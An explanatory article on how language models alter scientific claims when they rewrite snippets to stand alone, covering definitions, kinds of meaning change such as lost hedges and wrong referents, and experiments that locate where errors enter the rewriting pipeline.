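# How language models change scientific claims when they rewrite them to stand alone, and why the results are hard to check

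## What is a stand-alone rewrite of a research sentence, and why do tools make them?

A stand-alone rewrite is a version of a sentence that makes sense without the document it came from. Researchers in language technology call this task decontextualization and the original passage a snippet. AI research assistants, fact-checking systems and search tools for scientific papers use language models to make these rewrites because they show or process sentences apart from the papers they came from.

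A list of search results might include the snippet "We test our system on the CALLHOME Spanish-English speech translation corpus." A reader who sees it there cannot tell who "we" are and may never have heard of CALLHOME. A faithful rewrite would be roughly: *Bansal and colleagues test their system on the CALLHOME Spanish-English speech translation corpus, a collection of noisy phone calls between speakers of various Spanish dialects.* Newman, Soldaini and colleagues (2023) give this example in *A Question Answering Framework for Decontextualizing User-facing Snippets from Scientific Documents*, and they had two kinds of tool in mind.

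One tool is a citation explorer, which previews how one paper cites another. Its snippet comes from the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and contains the claim that "our" model beats an earlier one by Zhou and colleagues. The rewrite adds that "our" model is the Transformer and that the earlier work used LSTMs, an older type of neural network, for machine translation. The other tool is a research assistant. When a user asks which features a paper used, the assistant shows the sentence it relied on below its answer. That sentence begins "NPFST uses a POS tagger". The rewrite spells out "POS" as part-of-speech and explains that NPFST is a method for enriching a bag of words (a text reduced to its word counts) with a finite state transducer.

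Newman and colleagues point out that developers show extracted sentences, like the snippets in the research assistant, partly to protect against a model's inaccuracies, because the user can compare the answer with the author's own words. After a model edits a snippet, some of its words are no longer the author's.

### The definition

The usual definition of a stand-alone rewrite comes from *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021), which used sentences from Wikipedia. A rewrite is valid if a reader can interpret it without any context and it has the same truth-conditional meaning on its own that the original snippet had in its context. Newman and colleagues use the same definition, with the full text of a paper as the context.

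The truth-conditional meaning of a statement is the set of situations in which it would be true. "It reduced relapse" has no such meaning until we know what "it" refers to. The second condition therefore compares the rewrite with the snippet as a reader of the paper would have understood it, with pronouns and abbreviations already worked out. Two statements with the same truth-conditional meaning entail each other, meaning that whenever one is true, the other must be true as well. So a rewrite that says less than the snippet fails, even if it follows from the snippet.

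Choi and colleagues deliberately left out of their definition anything a sentence merely suggests. Suppose someone asks whether Croatia's football team has ever won the World Cup and is told, "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final." The reply suggests that the answer is no, and linguists call such a suggestion an implicature. A valid rewrite has to say that Croatia's best World Cup result so far was reaching that final, but it doesn't have to keep the "no". This exclusion probably loses more meaning in research prose than in an encyclopedia, since authors convey a good deal by where they put a result and which question it follows.

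They also assume that the time and place of reading stay the same, so "thus far" needs no editing. That assumption is hard to accept for an archive of papers. In *Pushing the Frontiers of Scientific Fact-Checking*, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite 3,615 claims from language-technology papers of 2000 to 2024. One rewrite states that pre-trained language models may have "degraded" because language changed "over the past few years". A reader would need the publication date to know which years those are, and the sentence does not include it.

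The annotators who worked for Choi and colleagues needed only a few kinds of edits to turn a snippet into a rewrite, and these fall into four groups. The shares below come from Choi and colleagues' count over 200 sentences, including some that needed no edit and some that no edit could make stand alone.

| Edit | Example | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement: pronoun or noun phrase | "The copper statue" becomes "The Statue of Liberty" | 40.5% |
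| Replacement: partial name or acronym | "Meg" becomes "Megan 'Meg' Griffin" | 11.5% |
| Removal of a discourse marker | "For instance" disappears | 3.5% |
| Added scope: one phrase | "In all fights" gains "in the Ultimate Fighting Championship" | 13% |
| Added scope: whole sentence | A film's Palme d'Or win gains "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival" | 7% |
| Added background | "Charles Darwin" gains "an English naturalist and biologist" | 10% |

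Adding a phrase that says what a claim applies to matters most when the claim is a research finding. The claim that a round lasts at most five minutes "in all fights" is false in general, but a phrase limiting it to one organisation's fights makes it true. In a paper, the added phrase might name a patient group, a dose or a dataset.

Background, such as the note on Darwin, is an optional addition that helps the reader and asserts something the original sentence didn't. The other edits recover what the sentence already meant in context. The description of CALLHOME in the rewrite above is also added background. Linguists disagree about whether a false aside makes the whole sentence false, but this hardly matters to readers, because the aside misinforms them either way.

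Even careful people disagree about how to rewrite a sentence to stand alone. Choi and colleagues report that annotators agreed 85% of the time on whether a sentence could stand alone at all. For a sentence about the death of Castor, some annotators judged the rewrite impossible, while two added "In Greek mythology" to the front.

### Why tools make them

Tools make stand-alone rewrites partly because readers like them. For each of 150 questions, Choi and colleagues showed raters the same answer in two forms at a time. Raters chose the rewritten sentence over the original sentence 730 times against 426, with no preference in 364 cases, and chose it over the whole paragraph 850 times against 456. People had written those rewrites, though, and the raters said which form they preferred, not whether the sentence matched the article.

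Rewrites also save computing. In the same work, a search system that indexed rewritten sentences performed nearly as well as one that indexed 100-word blocks, with about a tenth of the computation.

Newer systems need claims that can be taken out of their source and compared. *From Articles to Premises* (2026), which extracts evidence from fact-checking articles, compares verbatim sentences with rewrites that aim at "portability", because a sentence full of pronouns is of little use for checking another claim. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built *PaperTrail*, an interface that breaks scientific papers and a model's answers into claims and matches the two sets, so that a researcher can see which parts of an answer have support. They prompt Gemini 2.5 Pro for claims that are "atomic, faithful, and decontextualized". An atomic claim contains a single checkable fact. Without decontextualization,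 a claim such as "It outperformed the baseline" could match almost any paper in the collection. Maab and Yamagishi found that models judged claims from papers more accurately after a rewrite, across models and settings.

Rewriting claims to stand alone is also cheap enough to do for a whole literature. In *Drift Inspector*, Karimov, Ostarkov and colleagues (2026) extracted 346,010 stand-alone claims from 80,144 language technology abstracts to chart which topics grow and which fade. They put the cost at about $40, but no one will check that many rewrites against the abstracts.

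Some builders include the definition's second condition in the prompt. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) instructs GPT-5.1 not to change any factual claim in a statement or add a new one. How well a model can follow this instruction depends a good deal on how much information it has to bring in from elsewhere, and sentences from scientific papers need a lot of it.

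### Why papers are harder than Wikipedia

In a pilot by Choi and colleagues, the surrounding paragraph and the titles of the article and section held everything annotators needed to rewrite 80 to 90% of Wikipedia sentences. For the rest, they needed the full article. Newman and colleagues collected 289 snippets from scientific papers and found that the paragraph and titles were enough for only about 20% of them. Adding the abstract raised this to about half. For 15%, the missing information was in a paper the snippet cited.

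Part of this gap comes from the choice of sentences. Choi and colleagues selected theirs so that simple edits would work for about 90%, and they had already noticed that annotators had more trouble with Wikipedia's medical and mathematical articles than with its articles on popular culture and history. The scientific snippets could also be longer than one sentence. Still, selection would have to be very strong to produce a drop from over 80% to 20%. A more serious limit is that every scientific snippet came from an English-language paper on language processing, so the share for clinical trials or physics could be higher or lower.

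Newman and colleagues also watched five computer science researchers, each with at least five published papers, rewrite Wikipedia and scientific snippets by hand. A Wikipedia sentence took them 88 seconds on average (range 30 to 160), and a scientific snippet took 299 seconds (range 220 to 390). The appendix gives separate averages for two methods. Participants took 66 seconds for Wikipedia and 313 for science when they rewrote directly, and 110 and 555 seconds when they first wrote out questions and answers about the snippet. Scientific snippets therefore took roughly three to five times as long, though the exact ratio deserves little weight with only five participants.

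The participants' behaviour was more informative than the timings. Three of the five began taking notes. Four felt they had to read the title, abstract and introduction before starting on the snippet. Four ran into chains of definitions, where the explanation of one unfamiliar term contained others. None of this happened with Wikipedia. The explanation of NPFST above has the same problem, since it uses "finite state transducer", which many readers would have to look up. A rewriter has to stop somewhere, and every further definition lengthens the sentence and adds another statement that could be wrong. The aim is therefore to add no more context than the reader needs, which specialists call minimality.

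How much a reader needs depends on the tool, so no one can choose the right rewrite from the snippet alone. Newman and colleagues give two acceptable rewrites of the CALLHOME snippet. One adds the title of the paper that the snippet cites for the corpus, which suits a research assistant tool. The other describes the corpus, which is better for a citation explorer because it probably shows the title already.

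Much of the research on the task still uses the easier material. *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (Deng, Chen and Vlachos, 2025) uses the same definition and runs its main test on the Wikipedia sentences from 2021, which it describes as a widely used benchmark. A good score on those sentences doesn't show how well a method would handle a paper's results section.

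Newman and colleagues end with a warning about their own approach. Rewriting, they say, "may inadvertently introduce factual errors or alter claims", since language models hallucinate and can shift the meaning of a claim without anyone intending it. The purpose of the exercise makes matters worse. A tool rewrites a snippet so that it can travel without its paper, and a sentence that has left its paper behind is harder to verify. They say outright that the paper does not discuss safeguards against this risk, and that anyone who builds the method into a product must consider them. (They do ask tools to mark added words with square brackets, which is at least a start.)

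### Faithful and true

"Factual errors" and altered claims, which appear together in the warning, are different faults. A rewrite is faithful if it matches the source's meaning, and true if its claims are correct. If a paper reports an effect that later trials fail to find, a faithful rewrite of that finding is false. A rewrite can also be true but unfaithful, as when a model adds a dataset's correct release year that appears nowhere in the paper. Content that the source does not support is a hallucination, even when it is correct.

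*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) examined one-sentence summaries of news articles by the models of the time. More than 70% contained a hallucination, which either distorted something in the article or added something that a reader could not infer from it. Over 90% of the additions were wrong, so in that setting a lack of support was a good sign that an addition was false. But models pretrained on large amounts of text had the highest share of correct additions. Today's models are trained on far more text, so more of their additions are probably right, though this extrapolates from summaries to rewrites and from old models to new ones.

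A rewrite can add details that are correct but missing from the source, which makes errors hard to count. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) defines separate labels for claims that a reference text does not support and claims that are untrue. Someone who uses the first label to measure untruth will count correct additions as errors. *HalluLens* (2025) also argues for separating hallucination from factuality, but it counts a model's training data as part of the source, so a dataset's release year that the model remembered from training would not be a hallucination. The test for a rewritten research sentence has to be stricter, because readers will assume the paper's authors reported everything in it.

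Anyone judging whether a rewrite is faithful therefore has to name the source they are checking it against. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) presents a framework for this called Attributable to Identified Sources, in which annotators judge whether particular documents support a model's statement. When the missing context is in a cited paper, as it was for 15% of the scientific snippets, a tool would have to identify both the source of the finding and the source of the explanation.

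Karimov and colleagues make the same distinction in a working system. They check each claim against its own abstract but don't judge whether it is true. Three of the authors reviewed a sample of 136 claims from their smaller, validated collection, and counted a claim as good only if it was faithful to the abstract, understandable alone and limited to one contribution. The three rated 90.5%, 91.8% and 97.8% of the claims good. The two main faults among the claims that failed were unsupported details and background that the model had presented as the paper's own contribution.

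## In what ways can a rewrite change what a claim says?

A rewrite can name the wrong drug, lose a "may" or leave out which patients took part, and these faults affect a claim in different ways. An invented example makes them easy to compare, because each fault can appear on its own. Suppose a paper about a drug trial contains the snippet "It may have reduced relapse in this group, although the difference was smaller than in the earlier trial [12]." In this imaginary paper, "it" is 20 mg of drug X, "this group" is 84 adults with mild disease treated for 12 weeks, and reference 12 is a trial by Baker and colleagues. A faithful rewrite would be: *20 mg of drug X may have reduced relapse among 84 adults with mild disease treated for 12 weeks, although the difference was smaller than in the earlier trial by Baker and colleagues.*

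We can check whether a rewrite still makes the same claim by looking for a situation that one text allows and the other rules out. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026), a study of whether language models notice altered claims, uses half of this test, looking for a situation that the source allows and the rewrite rules out. The test draws on the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's 1978 argument that asserting something narrows the possibilities people still treat as open. For example, saying that an effect "may persist" leaves open the possibility that it will disappear, which "will persist" rules out. Applying the test doesn't require knowing which situation is real, so someone who has never seen a trial's data can do it.

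The other half of the test is whether the rewrite allows a situation that the source rules out. A stand-alone rewrite has to pass both halves because it must have the same truth-conditional meaning as the snippet. Each altered version in the table differs from the faithful rewrite only in the words shown.

| Change | Altered wording | A situation that separates the two | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
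| Wrong referent | "20 mg of drug Y may have reduced relapse" | The difference was smaller than in Baker's trial for drug X, and larger for drug Y | Replaced |
| Lost hedge | "drug X reduced relapse" | The drug did nothing, and relapse fell by chance | Stronger |
| Wider population | "may reduce relapse in adults with the disease" | Doctors already know that the drug can't help severe cases | Stronger |
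| Association turned into cause | "although its effect was smaller" | The drug had no effect, and the difference arose by chance | Replaced |
| Changed number | "among 48 adults" | 84 adults took part | Replaced |
| Wrong paper | "Baker and colleagues found that…, although the difference was smaller than in an earlier trial" | Baker's trial showed the largest difference of any trial | Replaced |
| Dropped condition | "treated for 12 weeks" disappears | The patients took the drug for a year | Weaker |
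| Added background | "drug X, a tablet taken once a day," | Drug X is an injection | Stronger |

### Stronger, weaker or replaced

The test checks entailment in both directions. If a rewrite drops the hedge from "drug X may have reduced relapse" to give "drug X reduced relapse," the rewrite entails the source, because a drug that reduced relapse also may have reduced it. The source doesn't entail the rewrite, because it leaves open that the drug did nothing. The rewrite is therefore stronger. A rewrite is weaker if the source entails it but it doesn't entail the source. If neither entails the other, the rewrite has replaced the claim. If each entails the other, the rewrite is faithful.

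If a paper's claim is true, a weaker rewrite is also true but leaves out information. A stronger rewrite could be true or false. Kaliutau, following the philosopher Paul Grice, points out that a stronger claim needs more evidence even if it is true. The trial of 84 adults provided only enough evidence to say "may have reduced".

Dropping a condition can make a claim weaker or stronger. The drug X sentence gets weaker because it reports what happened in one trial, and if relapse may have fallen among adults treated for 12 weeks, then it may have fallen among adults. But when a general statement such as "Drug X reduces relapse when patients take it for 12 weeks" becomes "Drug X reduces relapse", the claim gets stronger, because readers will take it to cover two weeks as well. The effect of widening the population also depends on how people read the sentence. If "adults with the disease" meant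 only some adults, the rewrite would be weaker than the source, but most readers will think of adults with the disease in general. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) warns that a doctor who relies on a clinical trial summary without the original qualifiers may prescribe an unsafe or inappropriate treatment.

Lost hedges can do similar harm. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a real chest X-ray report that listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) among the possible explanations for increased empty space behind the patient's breastbone. When Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased this finding, it gave COPD as the cause. A doctor who trusted the paraphrase might start treating COPD too early.

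Belem and colleagues say that a text claiming X "may cause" Y and one claiming X "causes" Y can have the same semantic meaning and differ only in how certain they sound. Under the allowed-situation test, they also differ in meaning, because only the first allows X to have no effect on Y. This stricter view suits stand-alone rewriting better, because a tool that treats certainty as a matter of style could accept "drug X reduced relapse" as a faithful version of the snippet.

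A rewrite can also add hedges that the source didn't have, which makes the claim weaker. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for clinical text, has separate categories for omitted findings, hedges turned into flat assertions, partial shifts in certainty, and over-hedging. Over-hedging was rare in that benchmark, and turning hedges into flat assertions was by far the most common distortion.

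The step from association to cause is usually called an overstatement, so the table's verdict of "replaced" may look odd. The first half of the snippet is already causal, with a hedge. The second half mentions only a "difference", which is a gap between relapse rates, whereas an "effect" is something the drug did. Neither guarantees the other. Chance can produce a gap when the drug does nothing, and it can also hide a real effect, for instance if the patients who received the drug happened to be sicker. In practice the worry is nearly always about unproven causes, because people act on them. Kaliutau cites a 2014 study by Sumner and colleagues of news stories about correlational health research. When the university's press release overstated the causal claim, 81% of the stories did too, against 18% when the release avoided it. (That study was itself observational, so strictly it shows an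 association between bad releases and bad stories.)

Edits to numbers can replace, weaken or strengthen a claim. Writing 48 for 84 replaces it, and changing "84 adults" to "about 80 adults" weakens it. Kaliutau made a claim more precise without a new measurement by changing "roughly" to "exactly" in a passage about a mineral that held "roughly 1.5 percent" water by weight. If the true value is 1.49 percent, the original wording is accurate but the edited wording is false.

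The characteristic risk of stand-alone rewriting is naming the wrong referent, because the task is to replace words like "it" and "this group" with what they refer to. The best real example comes from a related task, answering questions about scholarly documents. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a system that was asked about "BVI noise" and expanded the acronym to "Boundary Value Problem", whose initials don't match, instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction". The system then discussed monopole terms, when this kind of noise involves dipole terms, so its answer was consistent, plausible to an outsider and wrong throughout. It also often garbled parts of real references, such as the journal or the author, and such errors can credit a finding to the wrong paper.

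Models rarely say when they have guessed a referent. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), researchers asked models questions that lacked a referent. The models attempted 471 answers, but they stated which referent they had assumed or mentioned that context was missing in only 27. They were wrong 52% of the time. A model that rewrites a snippet normally has at least part of the paper to work from, so it should have to guess less often, but when it does guess, it probably won't warn the reader.

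Some changes pass the test and still alter the message. Suppose we swap the two halves of the faithful rewrite: *The difference was smaller than in the earlier trial by Baker and colleagues, although 20 mg of drug X may have reduced relapse among 84 adults with mild disease treated for 12 weeks.* Both versions are true in the same situations, but the swap makes a possible success with a reservation sound like a disappointment with some consolation. Newman and colleagues therefore extend the usual definition to require that each sentence in a rewritten snippet keep its discourse role (its function in the passage) as well as its core content.

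In a tutorial on editing manuscripts with language models, Whang and Dombrowski list kinds of wording that need careful human judgment, including reporting verbs, hedges, tense, evaluative adjectives and adverbs, and words that limit scope. The test would catch most careless edits to such wording. It would probably miss an added "striking", since "a striking difference" rules out little that "a difference" allows.

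### Contradicted by the paper, or missing from it

The table's "48 adults" contradicts the paper. The snippet doesn't mention "a tablet taken once a day", which may be right or wrong. Researchers call the first fault an intrinsic hallucination and the second an extrinsic one, terms that *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) takes from a survey by Ji and colleagues. Under the test, a contradiction rules out every situation that the source allows, while an unmentioned detail rules out only some of them.

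Whether an added detail contradicts the source or is only unsupported can depend on how much of the paper counts as the source. Suppose a rewrite adds that patients took drug X as a tablet, and the snippet doesn't say how they received it. If the methods section says the drug was injected, the rewrite contradicts the paper but not the snippet. A single sentence can prove a contradiction, but to show that a paper never mentions a detail, someone has to read all of it.

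A lost hedge doesn't fit neatly into either kind. "Drug X reduced relapse" doesn't contradict "drug X may have reduced relapse", and it introduces no new drug, number or patient. In *Epistemic Erosion*, Nnamdi, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a separate category, described in the subtitle as "an error class beyond hallucination". Kaliutau cites their work as showing that models can change how certain claims sound when they summarize or rewrite clinical, legal and scientific text.

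Naming lost hedges separately from hallucinations is useful because someone who checks a rewrite for invented facts will find every word of "drug X reduced relapse" in the paper and may approve it. But if hallucination means any content that the source doesn't support, an unsupported level of certainty is a hallucination too. Under either definition, readers need to know when a hallucination rate covers only invented facts, because that rate leaves out lost hedges.

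### When the added detail is true

A rewrite can add a true fact that the paper never states, for example, that drug X is a once-a-day tablet. People disagree about whether such an addition is an error.

Adding a true fact can still change what a claim says. A stand-alone rewrite is supposed to keep the snippet's truth-conditional meaning, but the added fact rules out situations that the snippet allowed. Readers also can't use the paper to tell a true addition from a false one, because neither would appear in it. And a fact that is true in general can be false of the study. For example, if drug X is sold as a tablet but the trial used a liquid version, a model that added "tablet" from memory would misdescribe the trial.

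But readers often need this kind of help, and a strict rule would forbid even the note on Darwin that Choi and colleagues accepted. The result of applying the rule can also depend on an arbitrary choice of source. In the CALLHOME example from Newman and colleagues, a checker who had only the citing paper might mark the description of the corpus as unsupported.

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch makes a related objection to research that scores models' summaries against abstracts. Abstracts are brief and cautious by design, so if the abstract sets the limit of what a summary may say, any step beyond its phrasing "is, by definition, scored as error". Grawitch is discussing broadened claims, but the objection also applies to added facts, because a detail missing from the abstract may appear elsewhere in the paper.

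Much of this objection no longer applies once the checker has the full paper and the works it cites. The exception is a true detail that appears in none of them, which is better described as a misattribution than as a factual error. If a tool marks the detail as its own addition and says where it comes from, there is little to object to. An unmarked addition should count as an error, but be recorded separately from false additions.

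### Changes in real rewrites of abstracts

The eight changes to the drug X sentence were chosen for clarity. For comparison, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) compiled a list of changes that models make to real scientific text in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, a study of whether journals can detect AI-written abstracts. They gave 4,000 abstracts published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* between 2009 and 2018 to 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. Each model compressed an abstract into bullet points, then expanded those points into a new abstract without seeing the original again.

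Nakajima and a research assistant compared 80 of the rewrites with the originals. These covered 40 abstracts, each rewritten once by GPT-5 and once by Llama 4 Maverick. They noted recurring changes, and Nakajima and Mizuno sorted the notes on content into 11 patterns. Several of these patterns match the drug X list. The dropped details included the name of a method, amino acid-coded mass tagging. As an example of added or altered content, one rewrite described a titration procedure that the original doesn't mention. The added background included a note that the hippocampus is "a brain region critical for learning and memory".

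The allowed-situation test classifies some of Nakajima and Mizuno's examples differently than they do. One rewrite narrowed a finding about Eurasians as a whole to "Europeans and East Asians". They file this under added or altered content, but by the test the rewrite is weaker, because it no longer covers people in Central or South Asia. Another rewrite dropped the word "weakly" from a reported increase, which they file under removed hedges. A weak increase is still an increase, so the rewrite follows from the original and is logically weaker. It sounds stronger because a reader who sees only "increased" will probably imagine something larger. The test therefore can't replace a judgment about what readers will take away.

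One pattern, adding claims of significance, has no counterpart in the drug X list. Models typically put these claims at the end, as in "thereby shedding new light on the complex history of human migration and settlement". Such a phrase rules out almost nothing, so it barely affects the test result, but readers will think it came from the paper. Undefined abbreviations cause a different problem. One rewrite used "MnSOD" throughout without giving the full name, mitochondrial superoxide dismutase. The claim is unchanged, but many readers won't understand it. Most of the other patterns, such as new notation and stock phrases, barely change the claim.

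Nakajima and Mizuno give no rates for these content patterns and say the reading wasn't meant to estimate how often rewrites change an abstract's substance. Only three patterns appeared in both readers' notes: undefined abbreviations, changed notation and lost details.

Across all 91,953 usable rewrites, the models kept on average between 74.8% (Llama 4 Maverick) and 90.4% (Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model from August 2026) of each abstract's numbers. These averages are inflated because abstracts with no numbers, about a third of the total, scored 100%. Leaving those out lowers the range to roughly 63% to 86%. However, the count also treats 0.37 rewritten as 37% as a loss, which makes the scores too low. Capitalised words, used as a proxy for names and technical terms, survived at similar rates, with uncorrected averages from 70.4% to 87.0%. Nearly two thirds of the rewrites were longer than their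 originals, so a lack of space can't fully explain the losses.

Changes also tend to occur together. Kaliutau had a model reword passages around one fixed sentence and told it to keep every other factual statement and qualification. A review of 24 of the results found a possible further shift in meaning in 20. The drug X table separates the changes to explain them, but a real rewrite could easily drop the hedge, widen the population and add background all at once, making the claim stronger in some respects and weaker in others.

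Both studies asked for much heavier rewording than a stand-alone rewrite needs. A tool that only has to replace words like "it" and "this group" can leave the rest of the sentence alone, so it should lose fewer numbers and qualifiers than these models did. But it may misidentify what those words refer to more often. The 11 patterns include no wrong referents and no findings credited to the wrong paper, but the models had little opportunity to make those errors, because an abstract is written to make sense without the rest of its paper and seldom cites anything.

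## At which step of the rewriting do errors enter?

To rewrite a snippet, a person or a model has to work out what a reader would need to know, find it in the paper, and put it into the sentence. Newman and colleagues built a system, QADecontext, that treats these as separate steps, then replaced the models' work with human work, one step after another, to see where quality was lost. Their models date from 2023 or earlier and are far weaker than today's, so the scores don't show how well current models perform. But a newer model still has to do all three steps and can make errors at the same ones.

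### One snippet from start to finish

Suppose someone asks a research assistant whether Dolores embeddings need fine-tuning (extra training) before existing models can use them. Dolores turns a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that other models can read. The assistant shows a snippet from the Dolores paper. According to the snippet, the only requirement is that the model accept an embedding layer as input. Many knowledge graph models do, and they can simply swap in the Dolores embeddings.

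In the first step, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (davinci) read the snippet and wrote three questions: what an embedding layer is, what Dolores embeddings are, and how "we" initialize the layer. In the second step, a search program picked three relevant paragraphs for each question, and a model answered it in at most one sentence. The first two answers were definitions, and the third just repeated the snippet. In the last step, davinci worked the answers into the text.

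The rewrite begins "[REF0's] model accepts input representations", where REF0 is a placeholder for the paper's authors. But "the model" in the snippet is any model that someone wants to combine with Dolores, and accepting input representations is a requirement for that model, not a description of the authors' own. The rewrite's next claim, that Dolores embeddings can replace the embedding layer in existing knowledge graph prediction models, omits this requirement and so seems to cover existing models in general.

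The answers don't explain either change. None of the questions covered which model "the model" was, so davinci filled that in while rewriting and got it wrong. It also dropped the condition, though nothing in the questions or answers called for that. When people supplied the questions and answers for the same snippet, davinci kept the condition.

### What the 2023 experiment measured

For the main experiment, Newman and colleagues had people do all three steps. Four people with experience of reading papers wrote questions about the 289 snippets. A second group answered the questions and marked the supporting passages, and a third rewrote the snippets to include all the answers. The final set has 487 question-answer pairs. About 41% of the questions asked what a phrase referred to, 31% asked for a definition or the full form of an abbreviation, and the rest asked for more background.

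They scored the models with SARI-add, which compares the words a model added to a snippet with the words a person added. It combines the share of the model's additions that the person also made with the share of the person's additions that the model also made. Scores range from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical additions). If the person adds "language technology" and the model adds "language tools", the score is 0.5.

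The best version of the pipeline scored 0.146. When Newman and colleagues asked models to do the whole job in one step, davinci scored 0.135 with the title, abstract, section heading and surrounding paragraph. GPT-4 scored 0.103, even though it nearly always had the entire paper. The 41.7% improvement that Newman and colleagues report for the pipeline is over GPT-4, and the improvement over davinci is about 8%. On the Wikipedia sentences from 2021, the pipeline did slightly worse than one-step prompting.

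Two of the authors also rated a sample of 60 outputs without knowing how the systems worked. They found 38% of the pipeline's rewrites convincing, compared with 33% for one-step prompting with davinci. The sample is too small to show that the pipeline is better. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear more than half the time (p = 0.57). Newman and colleagues estimate that they would have needed 1,211 judgements per method to detect a true difference of five percentage points.

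The raters accepted only 42% of the human-written rewrites, which SARI-add uses as its answer key. The pipeline therefore scores very poorly on SARI-add, even though raters judged its rewrites almost as good as the human ones. The two results differ partly because two people can add different words to a snippet and both be right, and partly because the human-written rewrites were not very good.

Neither measure tests faithfulness. SARI-add counts matching words, and the raters judged whether a rewrite cleared up what a reader needed help with. A rewrite could clear that up with an explanation that contradicts the paper. The experiment therefore shows where models' additions started to differ from people's. This is a clue to where false claims enter, but the experiment didn't count them.

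### Replacing the models with people, one step at a time

If a step causes most of the errors, having people do it should raise the score a lot. In the comparison below, davinci always did the rewriting and saw only the snippet, the questions and the answers. GPT-4 answered the questions unless people did.

| What people supplied | SARI-add |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.139 |
| The questions | 0.240 |
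| The questions and the passages with the answers | 0.274 |
| The questions and the answers | 0.527 |

Human questions added about 0.10 to the score and human answers another 0.25, while choosing the right passages added only 0.03. Claude, the other commercial model in the test, scored 0.547 as a rewriter when given human questions and answers. Newman and colleagues conclude that rewriting is easy, that asking and answering are hard, and that answering is the main bottleneck. This holds for the two commercial models, but two open models, Tülu and Llama 2, scored only 0.252 and 0.312 with the same human questions and answers, so rewriting was hard for them too.

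The jump from 0.274 to 0.527 probably exaggerates how many answers were wrong. The people who wrote the answer key had to include the information from the human answers. A model given those answers can therefore copy the right words into the snippet, while a model given a correct answer in other words loses points. Similarly, a sensible question that no annotator thought of leads to additions that aren't in the key.

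More of the paper often made things worse. When the rewriters received human questions and answers plus the supporting passages, the title, the abstract and the surrounding paragraph, davinci fell from 0.527 to 0.427 and Claude from 0.547 to 0.378. Extra text gives a model more things to add, and every addition that a person didn't make lowers the score. Some of those additions may have been perfectly good, but they also made the snippet longer and gave a reader more to check. (With the model's own questions and answers, the extra text made almost no difference, and 0.139 became 0.146.)

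The verdict that rewriting is easy has a larger weakness because SARI-add counts only added words. A rewriter can delete a hedge or a condition without lowering its score. Newman and colleagues print an example of this without commenting on it. A paper about finding social networks in novels contrasts its method with earlier work by Elson and colleagues, who judged how closely characters were related only by the length and number of their dialogues. The rewrite of this snippet made with human questions and answers doesn't mention Elson and colleagues, although the snippet came from the citation explorer, where that comparison was the point. The rewrite still scored 0.5, close to the best average.

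So the substitution tests are decent evidence that bad additions come mostly from the first two steps, but they can't show how often the last step removes something.

### How a wrong answer becomes a fluent claim

The clearest published example of an answering error comes from a passage in a paper on word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning a word has in a given sentence. Methods for this task often need adapting to a new kind of text. An earlier study chose the best adaptation method for each combination of word, original data and new data. The passage contrasts this with the paper's own approach, which "determined the method for each instance".

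In one example from Newman and colleagues, the question was what "each instance" referred to. The search had found the right passage, and the model's output was "Each instance refers to each word token of the target data." Newman and colleagues list this as a hallucination because, by their reading, the passage contained a different answer.

The rewriting step has no means of checking whether the answer is correct. It receives a confident sentence and an instruction to insert it, so the snippet would become roughly: *The authors determined the method for each instance [each word token of the target data].* The result is grammatical and specific, and it uses the field's own vocabulary. It also states as fact that the authors chose a method separately for every word in the new text. Any doubt the model may have had about its answer is lost by this point, because only the answer passes to the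 next step.

This example is not clearly an error, although it appears in a table of errors. Researchers in this field normally use "instance" for one occurrence of a word, which is close to what the model answered, and the passage doesn't define the term. To decide whether the model was wrong, someone would have to read how the authors ran their experiment. A reader who sees only the rewrite has even less information to judge by.

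Errors in the first step are usually milder, but they can lead to this kind of mistake. Davinci sometimes generated questions whose answers were already in the snippet. One snippet names "MT systems or dictionaries" as the outside resources that an earlier system used, but Davinci still generated a question about what kind of resources they were. Whether other questions were necessary depended on the reader, since an expert in summarization doesn't need to ask what a ROUGE score is. Each unnecessary question leads to another answer, which may add something false to the rewrite. Omitting a necessary question does a different kind of harm, as the Dolores snippet showed.

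### When the explanation is somewhere else

Sometimes the model isn't given the text it needs. This was a minor problem in the 2023 experiment, where human-chosen passages raised the score by 14 to 18%, while human answers raised it by 67 to 92%. With human questions, GPT-4 scored lower when it answered from the whole paper (0.209) than from three retrieved paragraphs (0.240).

The results in mathematics are different. In *LemmaBench*, Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat (2026) extracted lemmas (intermediate results in a proof) from recent papers and had models collect the definitions and assumptions needed to understand each one. The models listed these beside the lemma without rewriting it, so this tests the first two steps but not the third. In one mode, the model read everything in the paper before the lemma. In the other, it worked from paragraphs retrieved by a search.

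| Model | Complete, from the full preceding text | Complete, from retrieved paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.5% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4, with o3 as judge | 47.6% | 19.4% |

Each percentage is the share of 376 lemmas that a model judged understandable with the added definitions. GPT-5 and Gemini judged their own work. Mathematicians who reviewed lemmas that GPT-5 had passed confirmed 90% of those rewritten from full text and 85% of those rewritten from retrieved paragraphs, so roughly 71% and 42% of all its lemmas were complete. The human checks are not entirely consistent, since reviewers in one confirmed 96.5% of the lemmas that Gemini passed from full text, while the numbers in another imply about 79%.

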